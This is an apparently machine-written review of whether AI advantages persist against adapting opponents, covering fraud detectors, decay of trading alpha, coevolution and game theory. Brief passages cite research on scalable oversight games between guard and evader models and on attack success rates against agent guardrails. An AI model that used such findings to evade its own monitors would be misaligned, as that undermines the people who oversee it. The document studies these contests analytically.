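# Do capability advantages persist when AI systems compete against adapting AI opponents?

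## What it means for an advantage to persist

Many AI systems work against opponents who can learn. Trading models compete with other trading models, spam filters with spammers, and programs that guard a network with programs that try to break into it. The more capable side usually wins at first. Economists, game theorists, biologists and machine-learning researchers have each studied part of the question of whether it keeps winning once the weaker side has had time to respond. The answer matters most to defenders, who have to decide how long to trust a detector that did well at launch.

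An online shop's new fraud detector might stop nearly every fraudulent order in its first month. But the people placing those orders see which ones fail, and they learn a little from each failure about what the detector blocks. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes this pattern at Amazon, which runs the system in production. Fraudsters probe for gaps, and their orders tend to collect just under the threshold for an investigation. The paper distinguishes this from changes that aren't aimed at the detector, such as a month with fewer human investigators available. Either could worsen the shop's results, but only the fraudsters' learning is relevant to whether an advantage persists against an adapting opponent.

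### Leads, edges and half-lives

An advantage, or lead, is a higher chance of winning, or a higher return, than the opponent has under the same conditions. An edge is the advantage that one strategy gives. The shop's detector might have had its good month because a single rule happened to catch the season's most common fraud. That rule gives the shop an edge, but the shop keeps its lead only as long as it can keep producing rules as good. A capability gap is a difference in general ability between two systems, which researchers usually estimate from benchmark scores or ratings, and it may not produce a lead in a given contest.

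Edges and leads can last for very different lengths of time, and finance helps show why. Traders use "alpha" to mean return above what would be expected for the risk taken. A trading signal earns alpha until enough other people trade on it. If the alpha shrinks by a constant fraction each month, its size after t months is its starting size times e^(−kt), where k is the decay rate. The edge's half-life, the time it takes to shrink by half, is then ln 2 / k months.

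Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, split the rate into two parts:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which a signal fades without AI, and δ is the extra decay caused by AI-driven traders acting on the same signal at once. With θ at 0.012 a month and δ at zero, the signal's half-life is about 58 months. At the level of AI adoption assumed to be current, the model gives a half-life of 18 months, which implies a δ of roughly 0.027, more than twice θ. These half-lives are outputs of a calibrated model rather than measurements. The value of θ comes from a study of how returns fell after academics published the signals. Publication attracts traders, so θ probably already includes some decay from crowding.

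How long a firm stays ahead depends on how quickly it replaces its signals as well as how long each one lasts. A firm whose signals each last 18 months keeps its lead if it finds replacements fast enough, while a firm with one long-lived signal loses its lead when that signal stops working. Meng and Chen also describe a market in which every firm spends heavily on finding signals and none earns any net alpha. Because individual signals can decay quickly whether or not any firm keeps a lead, a record of decaying signals is not enough by itself to show whether one does.

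The same distinction appears in fraud detection. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce risk system that retrains whenever its main quality measure, averaged over seven days, drops 5% from its stable level after the previous update. Over 90 days the measure fell and recovered repeatedly, settling at 86% after the first retraining and peaking at 87% after the second. Each model version was soon replaced, but the operator's position did not get worse, at least on this one measure over three months.

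### Who counts as an adaptive opponent

An adaptive opponent changes its strategy in response to what it observes of the other side. This definition excludes a player who changes strategy only in response to the score. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (2026) describes a chess player with two styles. Her attacking style wins 45% of games and loses 55%, while her cautious style wins 10%, loses 15% and draws the rest. She is the weaker player in each game, whichever style she uses. But if she attacks in the first game of a two-game match, then plays cautiously after a win or attacks again after a loss, she wins the match about 38% of the time and loses it about 30%.

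Her opponent never changes style, and she learns nothing about him. She responds only to the score, so she does not count as an adaptive opponent. The example also shows that a player can lead per game without leading per match, so it helps to know which one a study measured.

### The arithmetic of a lead

The Elo rating, first designed for chess, is a skill score whose difference between two players gives the expected win rate. If the gap is one player's rating minus the other's, then

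expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 91%.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to games in which one AI model stands guard and another tries to get past it. They use the observed win rates to fit two ratings for each model, one for each role, because skill at guarding and skill at evading can differ. They then relate each rating to the model's general ability by a line that is flat at both ends. Below some level of ability a model cannot play the game at all, and above some higher level more ability stops helping. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however much their general abilities differ.

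Suppose the shop's detector starts 400 points ahead and its rating stays fixed while the fraudsters gain 100 points a year. It wins 85% of contests after one year, 76% after two, 64% after three and 50% after four. Its win rate falls by six percentage points over the first hundred points of lost lead and by fourteen over the last hundred, so the win rate may still look high when much of the lead is gone. The half-life of the advantage also depends on how it is measured. The rating gap halves in two years, but the margin over an even 50% takes about two and a half. If the detector also gains 100 points a year, the gap stays at 400 and it keeps winning 91% of contests.

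A defender with a 91% win rate is also less safe than that figure suggests if the attacker can try again. The attack success rate can be the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker gets the result it wanted, and the two can differ a lot. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a study of guardrails that check an AI agent's actions, counts a test scenario as a success for the attacker if any of five attempts works. If each attempt has an independent 9% chance of working, at least one of five will work about 38% of the time.

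### Four situations

There are four possible cases: neither side adapts, only the attacker does, only the defender does, or both do. The table shows the Elo example in each case. Each cell is the detector's win rate when one version of the detector plays against one version of the attacker, with both sides gaining 100 points a year.

| | Attacker at launch | Attacker after 1 year | Attacker after 2 years |
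|---|---|---|---|
| Detector at launch | 91% | 85% | 76% |
| Detector after 1 year | 95% | 91% | 85% |
| Detector after 2 years | 97% | 95% | 91% |

Neither side has adapted in the top left corner. Only the attacker has adapted in the top right, only the defender in the bottom left, and both in the bottom right.

A detector's performance can fall sharply even when no opponent adapts to it. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) test detectors of state-run propaganda accounts on archives of accounts that Twitter had already removed. They measure performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding hostile accounts without flagging innocent ones. The detectors average between 0.84 and 0.92 when trained and tested on the same state actor, but between 0.52 and 0.55 when tested on a different one, even though no operator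 in the archive was responding to them. A detector that gets worse in use is therefore weak evidence of adaptation unless its results are compared with those against an opponent that did not adapt. For this comparison, Tian and Rizoiu include a simulated operator that copies the behaviour of real accounts and never changes while the detector trains against it.

They also point out that earlier studies in their field let only one side adapt. Some updated a detector after a campaign came to light, and others trained bots to evade a detector that was never retrained. Such designs measure something useful, but they bias the result, because an attacker with unlimited time against a fixed defence will tend to look strong, and so will a defender who can study a fixed attacker.

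Even a test that lets both sides respond may not show whether an advantage persists. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes a snapshot, in which attacker and defender respond to each other with fixed capabilities, from a race, in which both invest and their capabilities grow. A defender who leads in the snapshot could lose that lead as capabilities grow.

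### Coevolution, the Red Queen and cycles

Coevolution, a term from biology, is the process in which two or more sides change in response to each other. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) recounts how the biologist Leigh Van Valen found in 1973 that the species in a group go extinct at a roughly constant rate, even though accumulating useful adaptations might be expected to make them safer. His explanation was that each gain by one species makes life harder for the others, which then adapt. He named this idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

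Red Queen dynamics occur when all sides keep improving but their relative standing stays the same. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in roughly this sense, to mean having to keep adapting just to hold one's place. Some biologists use it more narrowly. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* reserves "arms race" for improvements that accumulate and "Red Queen" for populations that cycle.

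A lead under coevolution can last, shrink or pass back and forth between the sides. It can last because one side finds a move that has no counter. It can also last through what Cartlidge and Bullock call disengagement, where one side gets so far ahead that all its opponents fail equally and selection has no basis for favouring some over others. A counter may exist, but nothing guides the weaker side towards it, so a large lead can last for a while. Leads shrink when the weaker side improves faster, as in the Elo example, or when the leader reaches the best possible play and the other side catches up.

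Competing populations can also cycle through strategies. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) gives a small example with four strategies. One population plays A, which beats the other population's B. The second population switches to C, which beats A, and the first switches to D, which beats C. But B beats D, so the second population goes back to B, and the first goes back to A. Each switch is an improvement against the current opponent, yet after four switches both populations are back where they began.

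In the simplest cycle, also called intransitivity, strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single ranking holds. Elo gives all three equal ratings and so predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side, even though the same strategy always wins between any two.

### Why current results cannot show progress

On the diagonal of the table, where each detector meets the attacker of its own year, the score is 91% throughout. It would also be 91% if neither side had improved. More generally, Simione and Nolfi point out that a flat score can mean that both sides have stalled or that both are advancing, and a rising score can mean that one side got better or that the other got worse. Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of such scores over time "effectively meaningless".

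The remedy is cross-play, which means saving versions of each side and matching them against opponents from different stages of training. If the newest detector does better than its predecessor against the same old attackers, it has made some progress that matches between current versions can hide. If it beats recent attackers but loses to older ones, the contest may be cycling. Biologists do much the same with microbes that survive freezing. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* describes time-shift experiments, which test one side from a fixed date against the other side from earlier and later dates. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that viruses from horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and did worse against bacteria from four months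 earlier, a sign of cycling. Laboratory cultures more often show steady escalation, so results from closed experiments may not hold in the open world.

Cross-play can show that a system beats every past opponent, which Simione and Nolfi call historical progress. This does not guarantee global progress, which is improvement against all possible opponents. They cite a 1998 experiment in which robots trained against a growing archive of old opponents steadily improved against the archive but ended up less effective than robots trained without it. One way to address this is to test on opponents from outside the contest. Kumar and colleagues, whose programs compete for control of a simulated computer, score each one against 317 human-written programs that were not used in its training. They also found 77% fewer three-way cycles when each new program trained against all its predecessors instead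 of only the latest.

The patterns can also be hard to interpret. Of 22 published cross-play plots that Cartlidge and Bullock collected, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten showed an irregular patchwork that could come from cycling or random drift. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* warns that cycling can look like steady escalation over a short period. Outside the laboratory, a full cross-play table is rarely available. For example, a shop can run last year's detector on this month's orders, but the people placing those orders were responding to this month's detector.

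This report reviews the evidence on which outcome prevails, starting with economic and game theory and market records of how trading edges decay. It then covers experiments in games and between attacking and defending language models, followed by the records of deployed detection systems and of cybersecurity in 2026.

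## Economic theory of how an edge in trading wears away

A trading pattern makes money only while a price is wrong, and trading on the pattern corrects the price. Suppose a share costs $100 and a pattern in past data implies that it will be worth $102 in a month. A fund that notices this buys shares. Its orders use up the cheapest offers first, so the price rises, say by ten cents for every million dollars of buying, an effect economists call price impact. After $5 million of buying, the share costs $100.50 and the next buyer can gain at most $1.50. After $20 million, the share costs $102 and buying it no longer yields a profit.

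A trading edge wears away faster when a second fund has the same data. Each fund wants to buy before the other, so a price gap that used to close over a month may close in a day. With enough funds, the gap becomes too small to cover the cost of trading on it. Traders call this crowding. None of the funds has to know who its rivals are or how they work, because each can respond to the price alone.

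If that were the whole story, competition would remove every edge, and nobody would have a reason to look for the next one.

### Why some mispricing has to remain

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) model this difficulty in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. They can pay a cost c to learn part of the risky asset's return, but nobody can know the rest. Traders who pay are informed. The others try to infer from the price what the informed traders know, but they can't do so exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random. A high price might mean good news or just a small supply.

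As more traders pay, being informed is worth less, for two reasons. The price reveals more of what they know, so the uninformed catch up without paying. There are also fewer uninformed traders for each informed one to profit from. Traders keep switching until paying and not paying are equally attractive. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve in full, that happens when

(variance of the return given only the price) / (variance given the information) = e^(2ac)

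where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, the uninformed traders' forecast has about 10% more variance than the informed traders' forecast. More random supply hides the informed traders better at first, but it also draws in more of them until the ratio is back where it was. Cheaper information narrows it.

If the asset's supply were not random, its price would reveal everything informed traders know, so no one would pay for information. But if no one paid, someone could gain by starting to, so the market would have no equilibrium.

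So informed traders can forecast better than the rest indefinitely, but the advantage earns them only enough to cover what they pay for the information. This assumes that the information costs every trader the same amount, c. A trader who could get it for less would keep the difference.

### When the edge is computing power

The information in that model is a fact that some traders have and others lack. Much of what AI adds to trading is better analysis of records that anyone can download. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, models this case. Investors share the same public history, each has a private clue, and some have algorithms that extract more from the history. For an investor with risk aversion γ,

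value of extra computation = (1/γ) × I(payoff; extra analysis | price, private clue, basic analysis)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Extra computing power benefits the investor only to the extent that it reveals what they could not already have learned from the price and their other information. When competitors run the same analysis and trade on it, the price comes to reflect part of the result.

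In a numerical version of this market, the benefit of upgrading falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 units as advanced AI spreads. When Shimao trained neural networks to trade with one another, the benefit fell by 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119, averaged over three training runs. Upgrading was still beneficial before subtracting its cost. These figures compare markets with different levels of adoption, so they measure how much an advantage shrinks but not how fast.

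The less capable side gained without improving its own algorithms. As adoption rose in the neural markets, seeing the current price became 12.4% more useful to an observer with limited computing capacity and 6.8% less useful to an advanced one. Shimao found a related difference in 58,807 quarterly earnings records of US firms, where adding current market data cut a simple model's forecast error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. The earnings data do not isolate the effect of AI trading, but they fit the idea that prices are most helpful to those who can do the least analysis themselves.

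### Skill that does not show in returns

An edge can also shrink as a trader invests more money using it. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, Berk and Green (2004) seek to explain why fund managers earn a great deal even though a fund's past returns are a poor predictor of its future ones. In their model, managers differ in skill, but trading costs rise faster than the fund grows because large orders move prices. Investors judge skill from past returns and move their money to the managers who seem more skilled.

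Suppose a fund manager's choices beat the benchmark by 5% a year before costs. The fee is 1%, and trading costs rise by one percentage point for each $100 million in the fund. Investors add money as long as they expect to beat the benchmark, so they stop at $400 million, where trading costs of 4% and the fee use up the whole 5%. The manager collects $4 million a year. A manager with an edge of 3% stops attracting money at $200 million and collects $2 million. Investors in both funds can expect only the benchmark return, so someone comparing those returns would see no sign of skill in either manager, even though the better one runs a fund twice as large and earns twice as much.

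In the working-paper version, Berk and Green (2002) fitted the model to data on fund flows and survival, and found the data consistent with 80% of managers having at least enough skill to earn back their fees. That result depends on the model. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles cases where a fund's investment returns push it away from its best size. He proposes an alternative in which investors learn whether a manager can identify expected returns from public information.

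All of these models describe where a market settles. Lo (2004), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, instead treats traders as a population under natural selection, who use simple rules of thumb and adjust them as conditions change. On this view, an edge need not fade steadily or permanently. It could come back if the traders who competed it away go out of business. Lo describes the framework as qualitative, and it gives no testable half-life for an edge.

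### A formula for the half-life

Meng and Chen do supply one, ln 2 / (θ + δ). They set the part of the decay rate due to AI traders at

δ = N × φ × ρ × a / λ

with N institutions, a share φ of them using AI, and a as the aggressiveness of their trading. The term λ is price impact. The term ρ is crowding through correlated signals. Each AI trader sees the true mispricing plus an error, and ρ sets how much of that error it shares with the other AI traders because they use similar data and similar models.

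Meng and Chen's half-life of 18 months requires AI traders to add about 0.0265 a month (δ) to the decay rate without them, which is 0.012 a month (θ). Meng and Chen put current adoption at 70%. If δ rises in proportion to adoption, the half-life is 58 months with no AI traders, 27 at 35% adoption, 18 at 70% and 14 at 100%.

As adoption rises, the half-life falls steeply and then flattens. The first 35 percentage points of adoption shorten it by 30 months, and the next 35 by nine. In a market of 100 institutions, the first to adopt AI shortens the half-life by nearly two months, and the 71st by less than a week. Meng and Chen correctly describe the half-life as convex and decreasing, but they also write that each entrant shortens it "at an increasing rate", which is the opposite. That phrase may be true of the decay rate δ. If the formula is roughly right, most of the decline in a signal's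 lifespan came early, and further adoption will shorten it only slightly.

The division by λ looks like a mistake. In Meng and Chen's own pricing equation, an order moves the price by λ times its size, so a larger λ should close a mispricing sooner, and δ should be multiplied by λ. They justify the division by saying that thin markets speed up arbitrage, but they treat a low λ as a sign of a thin market, when low price impact is a sign of a deep market. One possible defence is that traders place larger orders where price impact is low, but those orders move the price less per dollar. The two effects roughly cancel, which leaves δ proportional to adoption.

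The error affects the main numbers less than one might expect, because the calibration makes every version pass through 18 months. The table gives the half-life in months for all three versions. It uses Meng and Chen's equation for how λ falls with adoption, sets ρ to 0.6, and assumes that the AI traders' shared error varies as much as the asset's value does.

| Share of institutions using AI | δ divided by price impact, as published | Price impact cancels out | δ multiplied by price impact |
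|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 35% | 28 | 27 | 27 |
| 70% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 100% | 13 | 14 | 15 |

It matters more when comparing markets. The formula as published implies that an edge lasts longer where orders move prices more, so a firm using it to choose where to trade would get the wrong answer.

The role of ρ is also doubtful. According to the formula, AI traders whose errors are independent (ρ = 0) do not wear a signal down at all. But they all see the same mispricing and trade to profit from it. Their errors average out, so together they should push the price towards its correct level with less distortion than traders who share an error. Methods that differ only in their errors would therefore not protect an edge, and traders would have to look for different patterns.

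The half-life in Meng and Chen's model measures how quickly a single mispricing fades, which happens at speed θ + δ. Mispricings recur, so the average profit from the pattern stays the same as long as adoption does. If adoption rises from zero to 70%, that average falls to 31% of its old level and then holds steady. A firm that wants to know how long a strategy will keep earning needs to know how quickly the average falls, which depends on how fast adoption rises. Meng and Chen use McLean and Pontiff's measurements of returns after publication to set θ, the speed at which a single mispricing fades, but those measurements concern the decline in average profit.

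Meng and Chen's calibration table lists 18 months as the current half-life and derives δ from it, so their formula has to return 18 months. The paper's "Empirical Evidence" section is mostly calibrated simulation. The 42% rise in the similarity of institutional portfolios comes from synthetic portfolios built to resemble regulatory filings. The fall in the median quantitative fund's alpha from 3.6% to 1.0% a year comes from simulated returns, which Meng and Chen tuned to half-lives that shorten from 60 months to 18. They also propose three tests for a causal effect of AI, but give only the signs of the effects they expect, without estimates. They acknowledge that the causal link remains to be established.

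### Retraining on a market that one has changed

A trading model that learns from recent prices learns partly from the effects of its own trades. At Meng and Chen's calibration, a model retrained on such data estimates the pattern at 31% of its natural strength. This estimate accurately measures what is left of the pattern. A sensible trader would respond by trading less, which would let the pattern recover somewhat. Meng and Chen leave out this response, since in their equations how aggressively the model trades does not depend on the estimate.

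For example, suppose a pattern's natural strength is 1 and trading removes half of whatever strength the model last estimated. The first estimate is 1, so trading cuts the pattern to 0.5. The retrained model then trades less, and the pattern recovers to 0.75, falls to 0.625, and eventually settles at two-thirds. If trading instead removes one and a half times the estimated strength, the estimates run 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 and continue to swing more widely.

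Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the general problem, in which acting on a prediction changes the data that the next model learns from. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), gives the condition for repeated retraining to settle on a single stable model:

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The loss function, which scores the model's errors, must be smooth and curve upwards everywhere; γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how fast its slope can change. With squared error, γ / β is 1, so the example settles when ε is 0.5 but not when it is 1.5. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a stable model may not exist when predictions change the data strongly. Meng and Chen rely on the convergence result without showing in their main text that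 a market meets the condition. In Shimao's neural markets, several model coefficients settled when every round of retraining reused the same random disturbances, but kept drifting when the data were fresh.

Feedback of this kind also makes past performance a poor guide to which model is better, because a lead in backtests could easily disappear in use. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) compares a model that uses the full strength of a signal with a cautious one that uses a quarter of it. On historical data, the full-strength model has no avoidable error and the cautious one has a squared error of 0.56. The ranking reverses when many traders adopt the model being tested and their trades push the outcome against its prediction by the full size of that prediction. The full-strength model's error then rises to 1 and the cautious model's falls to 0.25. Schmitt also proves that the strength of this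 effect cannot be estimated from historical data recorded when nobody was trading on the model. The reversal does not mean that a cautious trader would beat a better-informed one in the same market, because each model faces the market that its own adoption creates.

Price patterns can also last longer when traders have to learn to exploit them. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, put AI traders that learn by trial and error into simulated markets for ten US shares, and compared them with ideal traders who already know how prices form. The learners found the patterns and traded in the right direction, but their experimental trades added noise to the prices that the other learners were studying. As the number of learners grew, they left more predictability in prices than the ideal traders would have, and earned less, because none of them could exploit the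 patterns fully.

### New mispricings

Markets also produce new errors. Funds that track an index have to buy whatever joins it, investors sell losing shares at the end of the tax year, and newcomers repeat old mistakes. Meng and Chen represent this by a regeneration rate g. At each round of retraining, the variance of a signal (roughly, the size of the opportunity) is multiplied by

1 + g − β × (crowded trading / its maximum)^κ

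In this formula, β is the strength of the feedback from trading, and κ sets how much worse heavy crowding is than light crowding. Up to a critical level of adoption, regeneration keeps pace and the signal stays at full size. Beyond that level, the signal's variance falls with the inverse square of adoption, so a quarter of it remains at twice the critical level. Signals that are crowded and slow to regenerate disappear first. The money that traded them then moves to the remaining signals, which lowers the critical level for those.

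The numbers behind this are rough. Meng and Chen set g at 0.02 and β at 0.25, but their formula for β gives 0.43 at the calibrated half-lives. With κ at 1, as in their baseline, using 0.43 would lower the critical level of adoption by about two-fifths.

### Who earns nothing in the Red Queen equilibrium

As their edge decays, firms in the model spend more on AI, which speeds up the decay. At the end point, which Meng and Chen call a Red Queen equilibrium, aggregate net alpha is zero, but any firm that stops investing falls behind. Managers also fear that departing from their peers will hurt their careers, so firms keep adopting AI even when it is no longer profitable.

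Meng and Chen's zero-profit result is narrower than they claim. Their definition requires only that the marginal firm, the one undecided between adopting AI and not, earns just enough to cover its costs, but they also assume that costs differ between firms. Suppose each adopter earns $10 million before costs, and costs are spread evenly from $4 million to $10 million. The firm with the highest costs makes no profit, the one with the lowest makes $6 million, and the average profit is $3 million. Aggregate profit is zero only if all firms have the same costs, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Under Meng and Chen's assumptions, a more efficient firm keeps its advantage even while every signal it uses is decaying.

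### What would make an edge last

In these models, an edge lasts longer when rivals use different methods that look for different patterns. Running more copies of the same system does not help, because agreement among copies counts as one source of evidence (*The Market Is the Reward*, 2026). Meng and Chen expect firms to become more alike, because they buy the same data and because a manager is safer failing with a standard model than with an unusual one. But crowding also rewards a firm for finding something that others have missed, and the theory does not establish which pressure is stronger.

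An edge also lasts longer when it is hard to copy. Meng and Chen argue that traditional managers need months to start trading on a newly published pattern and that AI systems need days, though they give no measurements of either. If they are right, an edge based on public records has little protection, because any rival with similar computing power can find it and weaker rivals can learn part of it from the price. An edge would last longer if it came from data that others cannot buy or from doing the same analysis at a lower cost.

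Fast regeneration keeps a pattern profitable when the traders on the other side have reasons to keep trading the same way. For example, an index fund has to buy a share that joins its index even if it knows others have bought first. But competing firms can trade on the same pattern, so a pattern that lasts for decades may give none of them a lead over the others.

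## Game theory of contests between opponents who both adapt

Traders mostly erode one another's advantages by acting on the same pattern. A fraudster facing a detector instead looks for whatever the detector handles worst. Game theory studies how well a player can do against an opponent who responds this way, and so whether the opponent can erase a lead by adapting.

The central result is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies to zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. Every two-player zero-sum game with a finite list of strategies has a value. One player can earn at least this value on average, whatever the opponent does, by choosing among its strategies at random with suitable probabilities. The opponent can stop it from earning more on average by randomizing in the same way. If zero means an even contest and the value is above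 zero, the opponent cannot remove the first player's lead by switching among the strategies it has.

### A model of skill and counter-strategies

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for money, and one of them also collects a bonus each round for being more skilled. The stronger player's payoff is

payoff = s + c × r

where r is 1 if its choice beats the opponent's, −1 if it loses and 0 if they tie. The bonus s stands for skill, and c is the value of having the right counter. The weaker player loses whatever the stronger one gains. With s = 1 and c = 3, the stronger player's payoffs are:

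| Stronger player's choice | Weaker player: rock | Weaker player: paper | Weaker player: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Paper | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 4 | 1 |

If the stronger player always plays rock, its opponent will soon play paper, and the stronger player will earn s − c = −2. If it plays each move with probability 1/3, it earns s = 1 on average, whatever the opponent does. The weaker player can hold it to that average by mixing in the same way, so the value of the game is 1.

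If s were 4, always playing rock would still earn at least 1. A lead therefore survives adaptation if skill (s) outweighs the value of a counter-strategy (c), or if the leader stays unpredictable enough. If the weaker player learns the leader's choice in advance in a fraction q of rounds, a leader who mixes earns s − qc. With s = 1 and c = 3, the leader stays ahead until q reaches a third.

Mixing has a cost. Against someone who always plays rock, the stronger player could earn 4 by playing paper, but mixing earns only 1.

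Many defenders do not mix strategies. They keep one that works until it stops working, then look for another. Suppose each player in the model needs one day to find the counter to the other's current strategy. The stronger player's payoff then alternates between −2 and 4 and averages 1, the same as it would get by mixing. If the stronger player needs five days while the weaker player still needs one, the stronger player gets −2 on five days out of six and averages −1, so it loses its lead by adapting too slowly.

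### What the guarantee requires

To use the minimax guarantee, a player must know the payoffs well enough to work out the right probabilities and must hide each choice until the opponent has committed to a reply. The guarantee also applies only to the average payoff, so a stronger player who mixes still earns −2 in a third of rounds.

Real contests are rarely zero-sum. When a shop blocks an honest customer, it loses a sale and no fraudster gains. The shop can still guarantee itself the same minimum payoff as in a zero-sum contest, because that minimum depends only on its own payoffs. An opponent with aims other than hurting the shop cannot push it below that minimum and might leave it better off.

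A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only the strategies on the list. Suppose the weaker player invents a fourth move that gives the stronger player a payoff of −1 whether they play rock, paper or scissors. The value of the game to the stronger player falls from 1 to −1 and stays there until they invent a new move too.

The lead also lasts only if the weaker player cannot acquire the same skill. In a symmetric game, where both players can use every strategy, either can guarantee a tie on average, so the value of the game is zero.

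### Transitive and cyclic games

The model adds a skill term to a rock-paper-scissors term. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that every symmetric zero-sum game splits in this way:

result of v against w = f(v) − f(w) + cyclic part

The first two terms are the transitive part, in which each player has a rating f and the higher rating wins. In the cyclic part, every player's wins and losses average out to zero across all opponents. A player's rating is therefore its average result against everyone, plus a constant shared by all players. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which uses the split to train language models on preferences, proves that the split is unique when every opponent counts equally.

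The ratings depend on which players are in the pool. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, all three moves have a rating of zero. If the pool contains two copies of scissors, rock's rating rises to 0.25 and paper's falls to −0.25, though neither move has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues use this example to show that adding copies leaves the underlying game unchanged, and the minimax mix still plays scissors a third of the time. A detector's average score on a set of test attacks has the same weakness if many of the attacks are near-copies.

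Attackers and defenders have different moves, so the contest between them is asymmetric. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) gives each role its own ratings in any two-player game, much as Engels and colleagues rated guarding and evading separately. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games lie on a spectrum between fully transitive and fully cyclic.

How much cycles matter relative to skill may depend on how good the players are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest at low to middling skill and narrows again towards perfect play, where results depend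 mostly on skill. In the model, c is large compared with s for middling players and small near perfect play.

Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in all nine games they tested. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in records of human chess games, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 records of human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

A game can have an enormous number of strategies of middling skill that beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, two programs use their early moves to identify themselves, then follow a script that determines which of them loses. Even in noughts and crosses, for any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies, there are strategies that produce it. No sensible person would play like this, but an AI system trained only to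 beat its current opponent could keep switching among such strategies without getting better.

The remedy is to train against many opponents at once. If a game has this layered shape and each new strategy must beat every member of a population, training will move up the layers as long as the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. In the chess records, groups of strategies at the same level were never much larger than 50, so a population of about 50 would be enough.

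A leading defender should be cautious about relying on the finding that cycles among strategies become rarer at the highest skill levels. That finding comes from games people chose because they reward practice and allow different styles, and fraud and network intrusion went through no such selection. An unbeaten record also doesn't prove that a lead will last. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a strategy that looks dominated may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed.

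### How adaptation fails

Opponents usually have to find better strategies by trial and error, and this search can fail in ways that affect who stays ahead. One failure is forgetting, since a population tends to keep an ability only while it helps against current opponents. A defender may lose the ability to stop a method that attackers have dropped, and the method may then work again. Forgetting can lead to cycling. *Experimental Evolution* describes the first observation of a rock-paper-scissors cycle within a single evolving lineage, in which types replaced one another but the last was no fitter than the first.

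Disengagement, in which one side gets too far ahead for the other to learn anything, can preserve a lead while making the leader worse. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock set two populations of 25 binary strings against each other. Each string started as 100 zeros, and the string with more ones won each contest. Mutation in one population favoured ones, so that population pulled ahead. Once its members won every contest, all the strings within each population scored the same, so selection had no effect. Random mutation then moved the leaders back towards 75 ones and the losers towards 50. In a typical run, one such period lasted 250 generations.

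Cartlidge and Bullock prevented this by giving the highest reward in the favoured population to strings that won three-quarters as often as the best string there. Both populations then reached a higher standard.

Neural networks can have a similar problem. Balduzzi and colleagues show that if Elo's formula holds, a network training against a much weaker opponent gets almost no signal about how to improve. Disengagement is less likely when losers can tell how badly they lost. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) evolved virtual creatures that competed in a physical simulation. He never observed disengagement, because even a badly beaten creature had a score it could improve. By the same reasoning, an attacker that can see how far each attempt got can learn more than one that sees only that it failed.

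### Better against whom?

Miconi argues that one player is better than another only relative to a set of opponents and a rule for combining the results. He imagines a player who beats everyone except one opponent, and that opponent loses to everyone else. The opponent is better head to head but much worse on average.

He distinguishes local progress, which is improvement against current opponents only, from historical and global progress. Natural selection directly produces only local progress, as does retraining a fraud detector on only the current month's fraud. When strategies cycle, local progress never becomes historical progress.

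The rule for combining results matters too. If the rule is to choose the player with the best average against known opponents, a player may lose first place as new opponents appear and later regain it. Miconi reports a proof by the computer scientist Sevan Ficici that if the rule is to choose a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game is the minimax mix, a mix displaced by new evidence is never reinstated. But this requires keeping every opponent ever met and testing against all of them, which soon becomes impractical.

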